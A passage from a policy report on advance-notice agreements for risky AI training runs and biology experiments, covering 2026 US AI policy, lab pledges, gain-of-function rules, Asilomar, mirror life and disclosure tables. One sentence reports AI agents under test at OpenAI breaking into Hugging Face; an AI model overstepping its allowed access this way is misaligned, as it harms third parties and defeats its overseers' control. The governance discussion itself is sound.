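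The paper's one piece of evidence that laboratories were already notifying one another is the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on the same day. The researchers admit that this may have been a coincidence. Even if it wasn't, one company could have heard about the other's launch from a customer or a journalist and timed its own release to match, so shared release dates are weak evidence of any agreement.

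All three notification questions were about deployment, which comes after the developer has trained the model. The only question about announcing a training run was about announcing it to a government. But when the researchers asked what was missing from their list, one respondent proposed that laboratories tell one another the size of their computing clusters and their training plans, to avoid mistaken beliefs about each other's progress. Joliot's team made that kind of mistake in 1939, when it overestimated how many rivals it had. The suggestion shows that at least one person in the field had thought of notice as a way to calm a race as well as to catch bad projects, though it doesn't show that the idea had wider support.

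The survey is more than three years old. Its respondents answered before AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and before more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to control the pace of development. Their views on advance notice may have changed in either direction.

### What governments learn beforehand

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the US federal government early access to frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials first develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development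 qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still comply. A developer can ask about an unfinished model, but the review itself comes late. Officials agreed the details with the leading companies in August, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though no one can recall them after release.

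This framework uses advance notice mainly to help trusted partners prepare. They get early access so that they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure before the model reaches everyone else. The framework has little influence on the decision to train the model, which the developer made months earlier, and other developers have no formal part in the review.

Companies would find it hard to base a private agreement on the framework, because the administration has not published it. According to Nolan, even a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the conditions for coverage. Companies therefore cannot just copy the government's criteria to decide when their own notices are due. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the Washington AI policy nonprofit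 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration in September to release the framework, arguing that Congress needs it to write its own rules.

Late notice also costs developers money. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that in the summer of 2026, Washington intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models over fears about cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that hears an objection that late has already paid for the model. Acting on an objection to the plan would have cost less, but the objection would have been harder to make because nobody yet knew exactly what the model would be able to do.

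The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation at around the same time, but they disagreed about how much power the government should have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum. All three plans relied on independent tests before release, so none would have provided advance notice of a training run.

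A drafter has to check several other texts before concluding that no government receives earlier notice. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but that more than 1,800 AI bills are before state legislatures and that California, Colorado, New York and Texas have already enacted risk-based rules. The overview omits the wording that would show whether any of these requires notice before training. The other texts to read are Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, on notifying the European Commission about very large models; the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order no longer in force; and the terms of the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Where a company already has to notify a government about a training run, an agreement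 could provide for it to send the other members a copy with the confidential parts removed, so that it doesn't have to write a second notice.

### Pledges and proposals since July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone because all of them face pressure from competitors. They did not ask for a pause or promise to announce their own plans.

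The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a planned approach better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. A mutual notification agreement is one of the few such mechanisms that companies could begin without new technology for checking on one another, though it would rely on members to be honest about their plans.

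On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, which they use to check whether a company's safety measures work as described. They might learn of a training run long before any rival or regulator. But each evaluator examines only one company, and nothing in the reported proposals would let them share its plans with the others. A notification agreement could, for instance, ask evaluators to confirm that a company had sent every notice it owed.

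Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could slow down whenever it liked, but that their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and to some extent on regulation. Such collaboration requires each company to know what the others are doing, because a company that slows down and hears nothing from its rivals cannot tell whether they have slowed down too.

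The White House accord of 29 September apparently doesn't require companies to announce planned projects. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document signed by Trump and the leaders of six technology companies. The companies promised four layers of control over their own models: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to ensure problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, but that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Companies could use the meetings to announce training runs to one another, but neither law firm mentions a duty to do so.

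Even a voluntary promise can acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like the accord may over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. If so, an established practice of giving notice could put some pressure on holdouts. It might equally make companies wary of joining, since a court could judge a member that later missed a notice by a standard the member had helped to write.

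At the end of November, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an article from the news site Axios, still reported no new laws and no real enforcement. That month's proposals came closer to advance notice than anything before them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) first observes that a sizable number of actors can now build powerful AI, so how each of them does so matters a great deal. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposed principles for American legislation would require a developer to assess risks when it begins to train a new frontier model and again when it begins to use the model internally. The authorities could halt training if the risk to society were unacceptable.

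An assessment of this kind would contain much of what a notice needs, and at the right time. But the reported proposal gives other developers no way to see it. Other developers are best placed to spot a technical mistake, though they also have the strongest commercial reasons to exaggerate one.

The proposal also includes something close to a standstill. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version voluntarily. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model, which could still do safety and security research in the meantime if the company judged this safe. Nobody outside the company has a right to reply during the 14 days, but members of an agreement could hold a reply period while the developer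 was already waiting, adding little delay.

Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as Amodei's essay, arguing for shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan also reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups can't. Sending a notice costs much less than an audit, so his objection is weaker against a duty to notify. It would be stronger if the notice came with a long standstill, because a small company may not be able to afford to keep its staff and computers waiting.

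Anthropic came closest to giving actual notice when it announced a delay to its next model. It had moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. He said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, and was continuing smaller experiments. Rivals therefore learned at least a month ahead roughly when a major training run would begin. However, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has done enough. It did not set a period for objections, and the published accounts of its announcement contain no estimate of the remaining risk that a rival could dispute.

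The announcement was public, which avoided the risk of insider trading that private notices would create. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq eleven days earlier. Mynavi News links falls in the share prices of several software companies to a passage in the essay about Anthropic replacing outside software with its own. A confidential notice to five competitors could easily contain facts that move share prices, so an agreement between listed companies would need rules about who may read the notices and whether those people may trade.

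There was also disagreement inside the laboratories. Ya Libnan reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Other developers would have had good reason to ask what those employees had seen. But they learned of these concerns from a journalist, and a report that many people are worried gave them very little to check against their own estimates.

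## Checking what biologists already announce in advance

Biologists announce risky experiments in advance much more routinely than AI developers announce training runs, but mostly to the bodies that oversee or fund their work. A university researcher in the United States tells a safety committee and then the agency funding the work, which may consult a panel of experts. Other laboratories able to do the same experiment usually learn of it from a conference talk or the finished paper. In a few cases, scientists have told their peers or the public beforehand, usually about a whole class of experiments rather than one laboratory's plan.

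### What is in force in the United States

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined two older reviews, one for dual-use research of concern and one for experiments that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives the policy's planned start as 6 May 2025. Institutions had prepared for it, but it was never put into practice. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

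Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. It also stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful or harder to control (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). A notice of 18 June then gave institutions until 30 June to search their existing projects and report any that qualified (Elliott, 2025). The government paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

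The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates a new review for projects that might turn into it. It replaces the 2024 policy and three earlier ones, and came more than ten months late. The new review needs a panel, which the agencies had to set up by 18 October, and detailed guidance, which was due on 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows until January. In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects already identified on hold. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still described NIH's guidance as pending a day before the November deadline.

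So the procedure below is official policy, but as of that entry the pause was what actually governed these projects.

### One proposal from laboratory to funder

Suppose a university laboratory wants to alter the surface protein of an animal virus to learn how antibodies recognise it, and some of the alterations might let the virus infect a new species. The policy lists seven outcomes, including a change in the range of species a pathogen can infect, easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. If the laboratory aims at such an outcome, or runs a substantial risk of it, and the consequences for society could be serious, no federal agency may fund the project. If the outcome is only a real possibility, meaning that experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, the project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and goes to review.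 A remote theoretical chance isn't enough to require review.

The lead researcher makes the first judgement and confirms it in writing. Because the answer here is "possibly", the researcher prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents on the committee. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful before it goes to the agency.

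If the agency is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that the dangerous outcome doesn't happen. The agency passes both documents to the new panel. The policy calls this panel an independent third-party review body, although federal agencies appoint it and its members include officials as well as outside experts. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies can contribute information. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for an urgent case, and the funding agency then decides.

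The laboratory cannot use the grant while it waits, so the review works as a standstill for anyone who depends on federal money. The review also continues after the award. If the altered virus unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Parts of the new policy would have helped in the horsepox case. Researchers must now consider informational risks as well as biological ones, and the serious consequences the policy covers can include an information hazard. One suggested safeguard is to warn journals before submitting a manuscript. However, Canadian researchers working with private money would not have had to follow this procedure.

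Using one panel for all federal agencies also removes a small version of the unilateralist's curse. If each agency judged projects separately, a researcher could keep applying until one was optimistic enough to approve the project. A researcher can still seek private funding or move the work to another country. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report privately funded work of this kind to their main federal funder, but only once a year, so the report may well arrive after the experiment. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials are still considering what to do about private research.

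### Who outside the funding chain can object

The policy has no step for telling other laboratories, public health departments or members of the public about a proposal and collecting their replies. A rival virologist can influence the decision by sitting on one of the committees, and a local resident might do so if the university appoints one. The panel will publish a yearly report of its recommendations with sensitive details removed, which lets outsiders criticise its record but comes too late to affect most individual projects. However, the panel writes its own procedures, so it could ask competing laboratories for confidential assessments without a new policy.

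The lack of public information is an old complaint. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed by how little the public would learn. His doubts about its successor concern the wording, which he says agencies could apply in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Others think the new policy is already too restrictive. In an account carried by 虎嗅网, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall says it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease, and critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that stopping broad categories of research would leave the country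 less able to respond to outbreaks.

These critics have a good case against a ban or a long pause with such a broad definition, but a weaker one against advance notice. A tuberculosis laboratory would lose little by telling ten others what it planned to do, and they could quickly reply that they saw no problem.

Outsiders can sometimes learn about an experiment before it starts by reading the minutes of institutional biosafety committees, which approve many experiments with genetically modified organisms in advance. Harvard Medical School notes that since June 2025 NIH has published the membership of these committees and expected institutions to post their minutes. But by then the committee has already approved the experiment, and nobody has to answer an outsider who writes in. The committees also judge mainly whether a laboratory can contain what it works with, and their minutes may say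 very little about possible misuse.

NIH proposed changing this system in August 2026. Its draft policy would replace guidelines that are almost 50 years old (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). According to NIH's published comparison (2026), all committees would have to keep their minutes in the same format, which would make them easier to search. Institutions would also have to post reports of accidents. However, a single committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments. Under the current guidelines, researchers must notify the committee before starting certain experiments with modified plants, but they don't have to wait for approval. The draft would no longer cover most plant research, so this notice requirement would end. The comment period closed in October, and NIH has yet to decide.

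### Notice regardless of who pays

In Great Britain, the duty to notify depends on the experiment rather than the grant. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a university or company must assess the risk of its work with modified organisms and place it in one of four classes. For class 1, the lowest, it has to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, only when it first uses a site for such work. Class 2 work needs its own notification. Before starting class 3 or 4 work, the laboratory must wait for the regulator's written consent, which can take up to 90 days.

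The regulator also keeps a public register of the notifications, but can leave out confidential details. This is closer to a mutual notification agreement than anything in the American policy, because privately funded competitors have to notify too and other laboratories can look up what they have declared. But the regulations don't require anyone to ask those laboratories for an opinion. And because the classes are based on how much containment an organism needs, a harmless organism made by a method that someone could misuse might fall in a low class.

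Anyone drafting an agreement in Britain could use the existing notification as the first page of the notice, then add the purpose of the work, how its results could be misused and a deadline for replies.

### Recombinant DNA

The best example of a notice that changed a plan was unintentional. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into bacteria that live in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object because he worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the viral genes. Berg disagreed at first, but after consulting other scientists he found that he couldn't rule out the danger and postponed the experiment.

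Neither Mertz nor Berg was obliged to act as they did, she in telling others about the experiment and he in listening to the objection. A notification agreement is meant to make the same sequence routine: a plan, a specific objection from someone who knows the subject, further advice, and a decision by the person who proposed the work. Berg could also act on the objection easily because he had not yet done the experiment.

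Other laboratories soon learned to join DNA from different species, so one person's restraint was no longer enough. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting in early 1975. Laboratories generally complied, though nobody could have punished them for refusing.

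About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with containment precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The participants concentrated on accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside. NIH turned the recommendations into its first guidelines in 1976.

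The pause probably held because it was narrow and had a planned end. It also helped that the people who called for it were among those best able to do the experiments. Joliot was in a similar position in 1939, but the request came from outsiders, and he would have had to stay silent indefinitely about results he already had.

After Asilomar, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee examined proposals in public meetings. For a few kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to fight it, the guidelines for many years required NIH to publish the proposal and allow 15 days for comments before the committee considered it. The mutual notification agreements imagined for biology rarely go as far as public notice with a fixed comment period.

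The committee later spent much of its time on gene therapy, in which doctors put genetic material into patients. Researchers presented their plans, experts questioned them, and members of the public could attend and speak. NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials in the 1990s and restricted public review to unusual trials in 2016. In 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual trials and gave it a broader advisory role, arguing that the drug regulator and local committees already reviewed them. Those bodies do check each trial, but without the open discussion in which one company could learn from objections to another's plan.

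This history gives some support to Armstrong's point that notice adds little where later checks are strong. As gene therapy became an ordinary branch of medicine with its own regulators, a national public hearing for each trial became harder to justify. Public review may still have been useful in the early years, when nobody knew which trials were ordinary.

### The influenza pause

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Governments and other scientists began to argue about the experiments only after both groups had done them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work of this kind to give others time to discuss it.

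The researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013 but agreed that laboratories should not restart where governments had not yet settled the conditions for the work, so American-funded groups had to keep waiting. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the rules followed in February. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) noted in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that the new funding requirements covered 14 agents besides H5N1 and that some people who wanted tougher oversight were unhappy with them.

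The pause did what its participants had promised. Almost everyone doing this kind of work took part, including both of the groups whose experiments had led to it. The pause also gave governments time to act. Two months in, the United States issued a policy that required agencies to review work that makes certain pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, and allowed them to end funding for it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

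But the researchers had not agreed on what would count as an answer, so however long they discussed the risk, they could not know whether they had satisfied their critics. They eventually restarted while many of those critics still objected. Klotz and Koblentz date the American rules for deciding whether to fund similar experiments to December 2017, six years after the controversy began. Researchers who pause voluntarily can't wait that long. They need to agree in advance who will judge the replies and what happens if the judges are late, or the most impatient member will in effect choose the end date.

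### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror cell would be made entirely of them. Nobody has built one, but several scientists had hoped to, partly to find out how life works and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and might make good drugs.

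In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells herself. The scientists argued that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack them either. If so, an escaped mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, and perhaps nothing would stop it. The group concluded that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be this dangerous. They thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away.

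They published the technical report so that others could look for mistakes, and planned meetings for 2025, which took place in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food has the wrong handedness. The researchers had considered this and replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Another worry is that restrictions would spread to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce and may be medically useful, which the researchers wanted to leave unrestricted. The disagreement has since moved towards timing. 虎嗅网 reported that scientists were divided over whether to prohibit the work at this stage, and that no government had passed a law against it.

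The US government has nevertheless stopped funding the creation of mirror organisms. A footnote in its July 2026 policy, issued 19 months after the article, lists this as forbidden research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes such work, calls this excellent and in line with what many of the article's signatories were thinking. The footnote doesn't prove that the article caused the change, but it is hard to think of another reason for a policy on pathogens to mention cells that nobody has made. Like the rest of the policy, the ban applies only to federal funding, and it allows purely computational work unless a foreign party on the government's list of concerns takes part.

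Mirror life shows what early notice can achieve when those able to do the work want others to examine it. The scientists had no rival about to finish first and no product to protect. They could safely describe the danger in public because it was years away, whereas a warning about something that a small laboratory could make next month would itself be an information hazard. Their detailed, published objection also makes it difficult for anyone who later wants to build a mirror cell to claim that nobody saw the problem.

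The group produced a dissenting risk assessment but no notice of a planned project. A laboratory outside the group that decides to go ahead has not promised to warn anyone. A notification agreement among the groups that make large mirror molecules, which are the likely intermediate steps, would cover this gap without restricting their useful work.

### Declarations between states

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded what they share. Governments declare their high-security laboratories, biodefence research programmes and vaccine factories, along with unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and any past weapons programmes. The declarations are due by 15 April and cover the previous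 calendar year. In recent years, roughly half of the nearly 190 member states have submitted one.

The declarations describe existing facilities and work, not plans. The forms used to make one exception by asking about planned scientific conferences and similar contacts, but the members dropped that question in 2011. A government that reads about a worrying programme can ask questions or call for consultations, though the programme may have been running for more than a year by then. Some governments publish their declarations and others show them only to fellow members, so a laboratory may be unable to read the declarations that cover its foreign competitors.

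The declarations could still help anyone drafting an agreement decide whom to invite and avoid the mistake Joliot's team made of overcounting rivals. A list of high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes gives at least a rough count of places that could carry out certain dangerous experiments. It omits those in states that declare nothing, and it will miss more laboratories as ordinary ones become able to do such work.

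## Deciding which projects need a notice and what it says

An agreement fails immediately if a member doesn't realise that it owes a notice, and gradually if members get so many notices that they stop reading them. The range of projects that need a notice therefore has to suit the length of the notice. An agreement can require notices for many kinds of project if each one takes half an hour to write and five minutes to read, but if a notice takes a month to write, members will look for reasons why their projects don't qualify.

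### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Small specialised models, and gains from better methods | Large training runs that repeat a familiar recipe |
| A list of experiments | Dangerous work that nobody thought of when writing the list | Routine work that happens to match an entry |
| Expected capability | Abilities that surprise the developer | Models that turn out weaker than forecast |
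| Significant harm to others | Projects whose planners see no danger | Almost anything, if a cautious lawyer applies it |

The amount of computing is the easiest criterion to apply. Developers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and they know roughly how many a training run will take because they have to reserve the hardware. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that regulators often use it as a rough guide to which models need extra scrutiny. Members could therefore borrow an existing legal figure, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. But better methods can produce the same ability with less computing, so members would have to keep revising the figure. A model that designs proteins also needs far less computing than a general chatbot. The now-revoked Executive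 Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one. The count also has to include every stage of training, or a developer could stay under the limit by splitting one project in two.

A list of experiments suits biology better, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with hardly any computing. The main choice is between listing organisms and listing outcomes. When Smith and Sandbrink wrote in 2022, the American dual-use policies covered 15 agents and toxins, including variola but not horsepox. An entry for "recreating an extinct virus" would have been more likely to cover the horsepox project, but it would lose this advantage if it applied only to listed organisms. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research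 organisation RAND, repeats seven outcomes from American policy, and the last covers recreating an extinct agent only if it is "listed in the policy".

People also overlook lists of what they must declare. The student competition iGEM, in which teams engineer living things, requires teams to declare any plan to use a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a wild population. According to *iGEM and Gene Drives*, many teams don't know the safety rules or fail to follow them. The organisers therefore make every team complete a safety form twice per competition. They also read the teams' general project descriptions, which can reveal work that a team never thought to declare. An agreement could copy this with little effort by having each member circulate a one-line description of every new project in a risky field, whether or not the member thinks it needs a notice.

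Expected capability is closer to what people worry about, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Companies already define levels of this kind, including Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, but members would need a shared scale. The forecast comes from the company that wants to go ahead, and it may be wrong. Developers rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing and data used to train it, but Belfield warns that these are not an exact science and that surprises happen during training.

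A general test, such as "could this project seriously harm people outside the organisation?", is the only one of the four that could catch something entirely new. But the people planning the project apply it, and given the unilateralist's curse, we should expect them to be the ones who most underestimate the danger. In the earlier model, a bad project has a value of −1 and a typical error is 1. If members could skip the notice whenever they estimated a project's value at more than 0.5, about 42% of the mistaken decisions to go ahead would come without a notice. With a cut-off of 1, the figure would still be 14%. The test should therefore be whether an informed outsider could reasonably fear harm, even if the planners expect none.

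Drafters can combine these tests. A workable rule would require a notice when a project passes a computing threshold, matches a list of outcomes, or meets the general test in the opinion of any one of several named people in the organisation. Letting one person trigger a notice has the same bias as letting one person veto a project, but a mistake here leads to an unnecessary email rather than an abandoned project. The RAND paper's first form takes a similar approach. Its first question is whether the project is likely to create or worsen an information hazard, and researchers who answer "maybe" have to complete the form just like those who answer "yes". Those who answer "no" can skip the other questions about the hazard. According to the paper, the form should take less than half an hour.

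### Exploratory work and changed plans

A clinical trial is fairly easy to announce because the researchers know which drug they will give to whom and what they will measure. Smith and Sandbrink point out that much of the biology people worry about is exploratory: the researchers are looking for something or building a tool, and they can't define their aims and methods well enough in advance. Training an AI model is similar, since the developer knows how the model will be trained but not everything it will be able to do.

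Researchers can announce the limits of a search even when they can't predict its results. A laboratory that plans to test thousands of altered enzymes can state which organisms it will use, what kinds of changes it will make, and what result would lead it to stop, all before it knows which enzymes will work. An AI developer can similarly name the tests it will run during training and the scores at which it will pause. Critics can then object to specifics, such as a stopping point they consider too high.

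The RAND framework handles the same uncertainty by repeating the assessment. Researchers fill in a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the middle of the project, because the hazards may not be clear before then. At the end they complete both forms again, and managers compare the answers with the earlier ones. RAND designed this process for its own studies, where the main decision is what to publish. For an experiment that is dangerous in itself, a check as late as the eighth week may come too late, so it can only supplement a notice before the start.

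A changed plan should get a new notice if the change could have altered anyone's reply to the first one. Examples include adding virus sequences to the training data, dropping a safeguard, and deciding to publish a model that the notice described as private. An unexpected result can count as a change even if the researchers have followed the plan exactly. Small changes, such as moving the start date back a month, need only be recorded in a log that members can read. The new notice should delay only the affected part of the work, because a laboratory that has to stop everything whenever it reports a change will have a reason to overlook changes.

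### What to tell whom before an AI training run

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that companies could disclose before a training run to keep these promises. He considers disclosure both to the public and to trusted bodies such as the company's home government.

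He settles the division for only some items. He would give the public a statement that security measures are adequate and share the details only with trusted bodies. He sees little reason to hide who will test the model, because companies publish that afterwards. For dates, computing, data, and expected capability, he gives arguments on both sides and says companies must weigh them. The rest of the division below, including the whole last column, is based on what each audience would need to prepare or object.

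| Information | Public | Government | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Approximate start | Both dates | Start date, so that they can reply in time |
| Computing | Whether it passes a threshold | Expected total | A broad range |
| Training data | General description | Biological data, and steps against tampering | Whether it includes agreed hazardous kinds |
| Expected capability and risks | Whether the model may approach a risk threshold | Full forecast | Risk assessment without forecasts of commercial performance |
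| Monitoring during training | Outline | Full plan | Tests and stopping points |
| Computing cluster | Owner and energy source | Location and capacity as well | Nothing beyond the public facts |
| Security measures | Whether they are adequate | Full details | Whether they are adequate |
| Who will test the model | Names, time and resources | The same | The same |

Belfield expects the burden to be small. A frontier training run is long and expensive, and the company already knows when, where, and how it will happen. If the company is keeping its other promises, it also has forecasts of the model's abilities and a plan for testing them. This argument is convincing about the work of writing the notice, but it doesn't cover the time needed to answer replies or the burden of waiting for them.

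Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A rival that knows a project's dates could estimate when the product will appear and might hurry to launch first. The amount of computing reveals a large part of a company's costs. Companies guard their data because it may give them an advantage that competitors don't know about, and Belfield mentions the allegation that some also fear lawsuits over copyrighted material. He would send sensitive facts to governments, partly because a private exchange among a few competitors can raise problems under competition law.

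His main security concern is describing defences, because an attacker can also use a list of them to see what is missing. He is less worried about disclosing a computing cluster's location. He argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that anyone with satellite images can see its power supply. That seems right for the largest sites, but rivals don't need the location to judge whether the project is a good idea.

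Dividing up the information limits who can check it. Belfield observes that four of the items (duration, computing, data and expected capability) can be checked against one another, because scaling laws imply that they should fit together. A company that reports a huge amount of computing and a modest forecast would need to explain the mismatch. Only someone who sees all four items can make this comparison, and in the division above that is the government. If no government takes part, an independent reader could do it and tell the members only whether the figures are consistent.

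Belfield's list is mainly meant to help outsiders prepare and to hold companies to what they said. It is less useful to someone who wants to object, because none of the eight items covers why the company wants the model, what alternatives it has considered or what would persuade it to change its plans. A notice that invites objections has to include all three.

### Gene drives: one laboratory announces everything

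Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tried for several years to make advance notice normal in gene drive research. An animal usually passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, to 99% in some laboratory insects, so a trait can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive. In 2014 Esvelt was among the first to describe publicly how to build a gene drive with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The drive carries instructions for CRISPR. In an animal that inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive.

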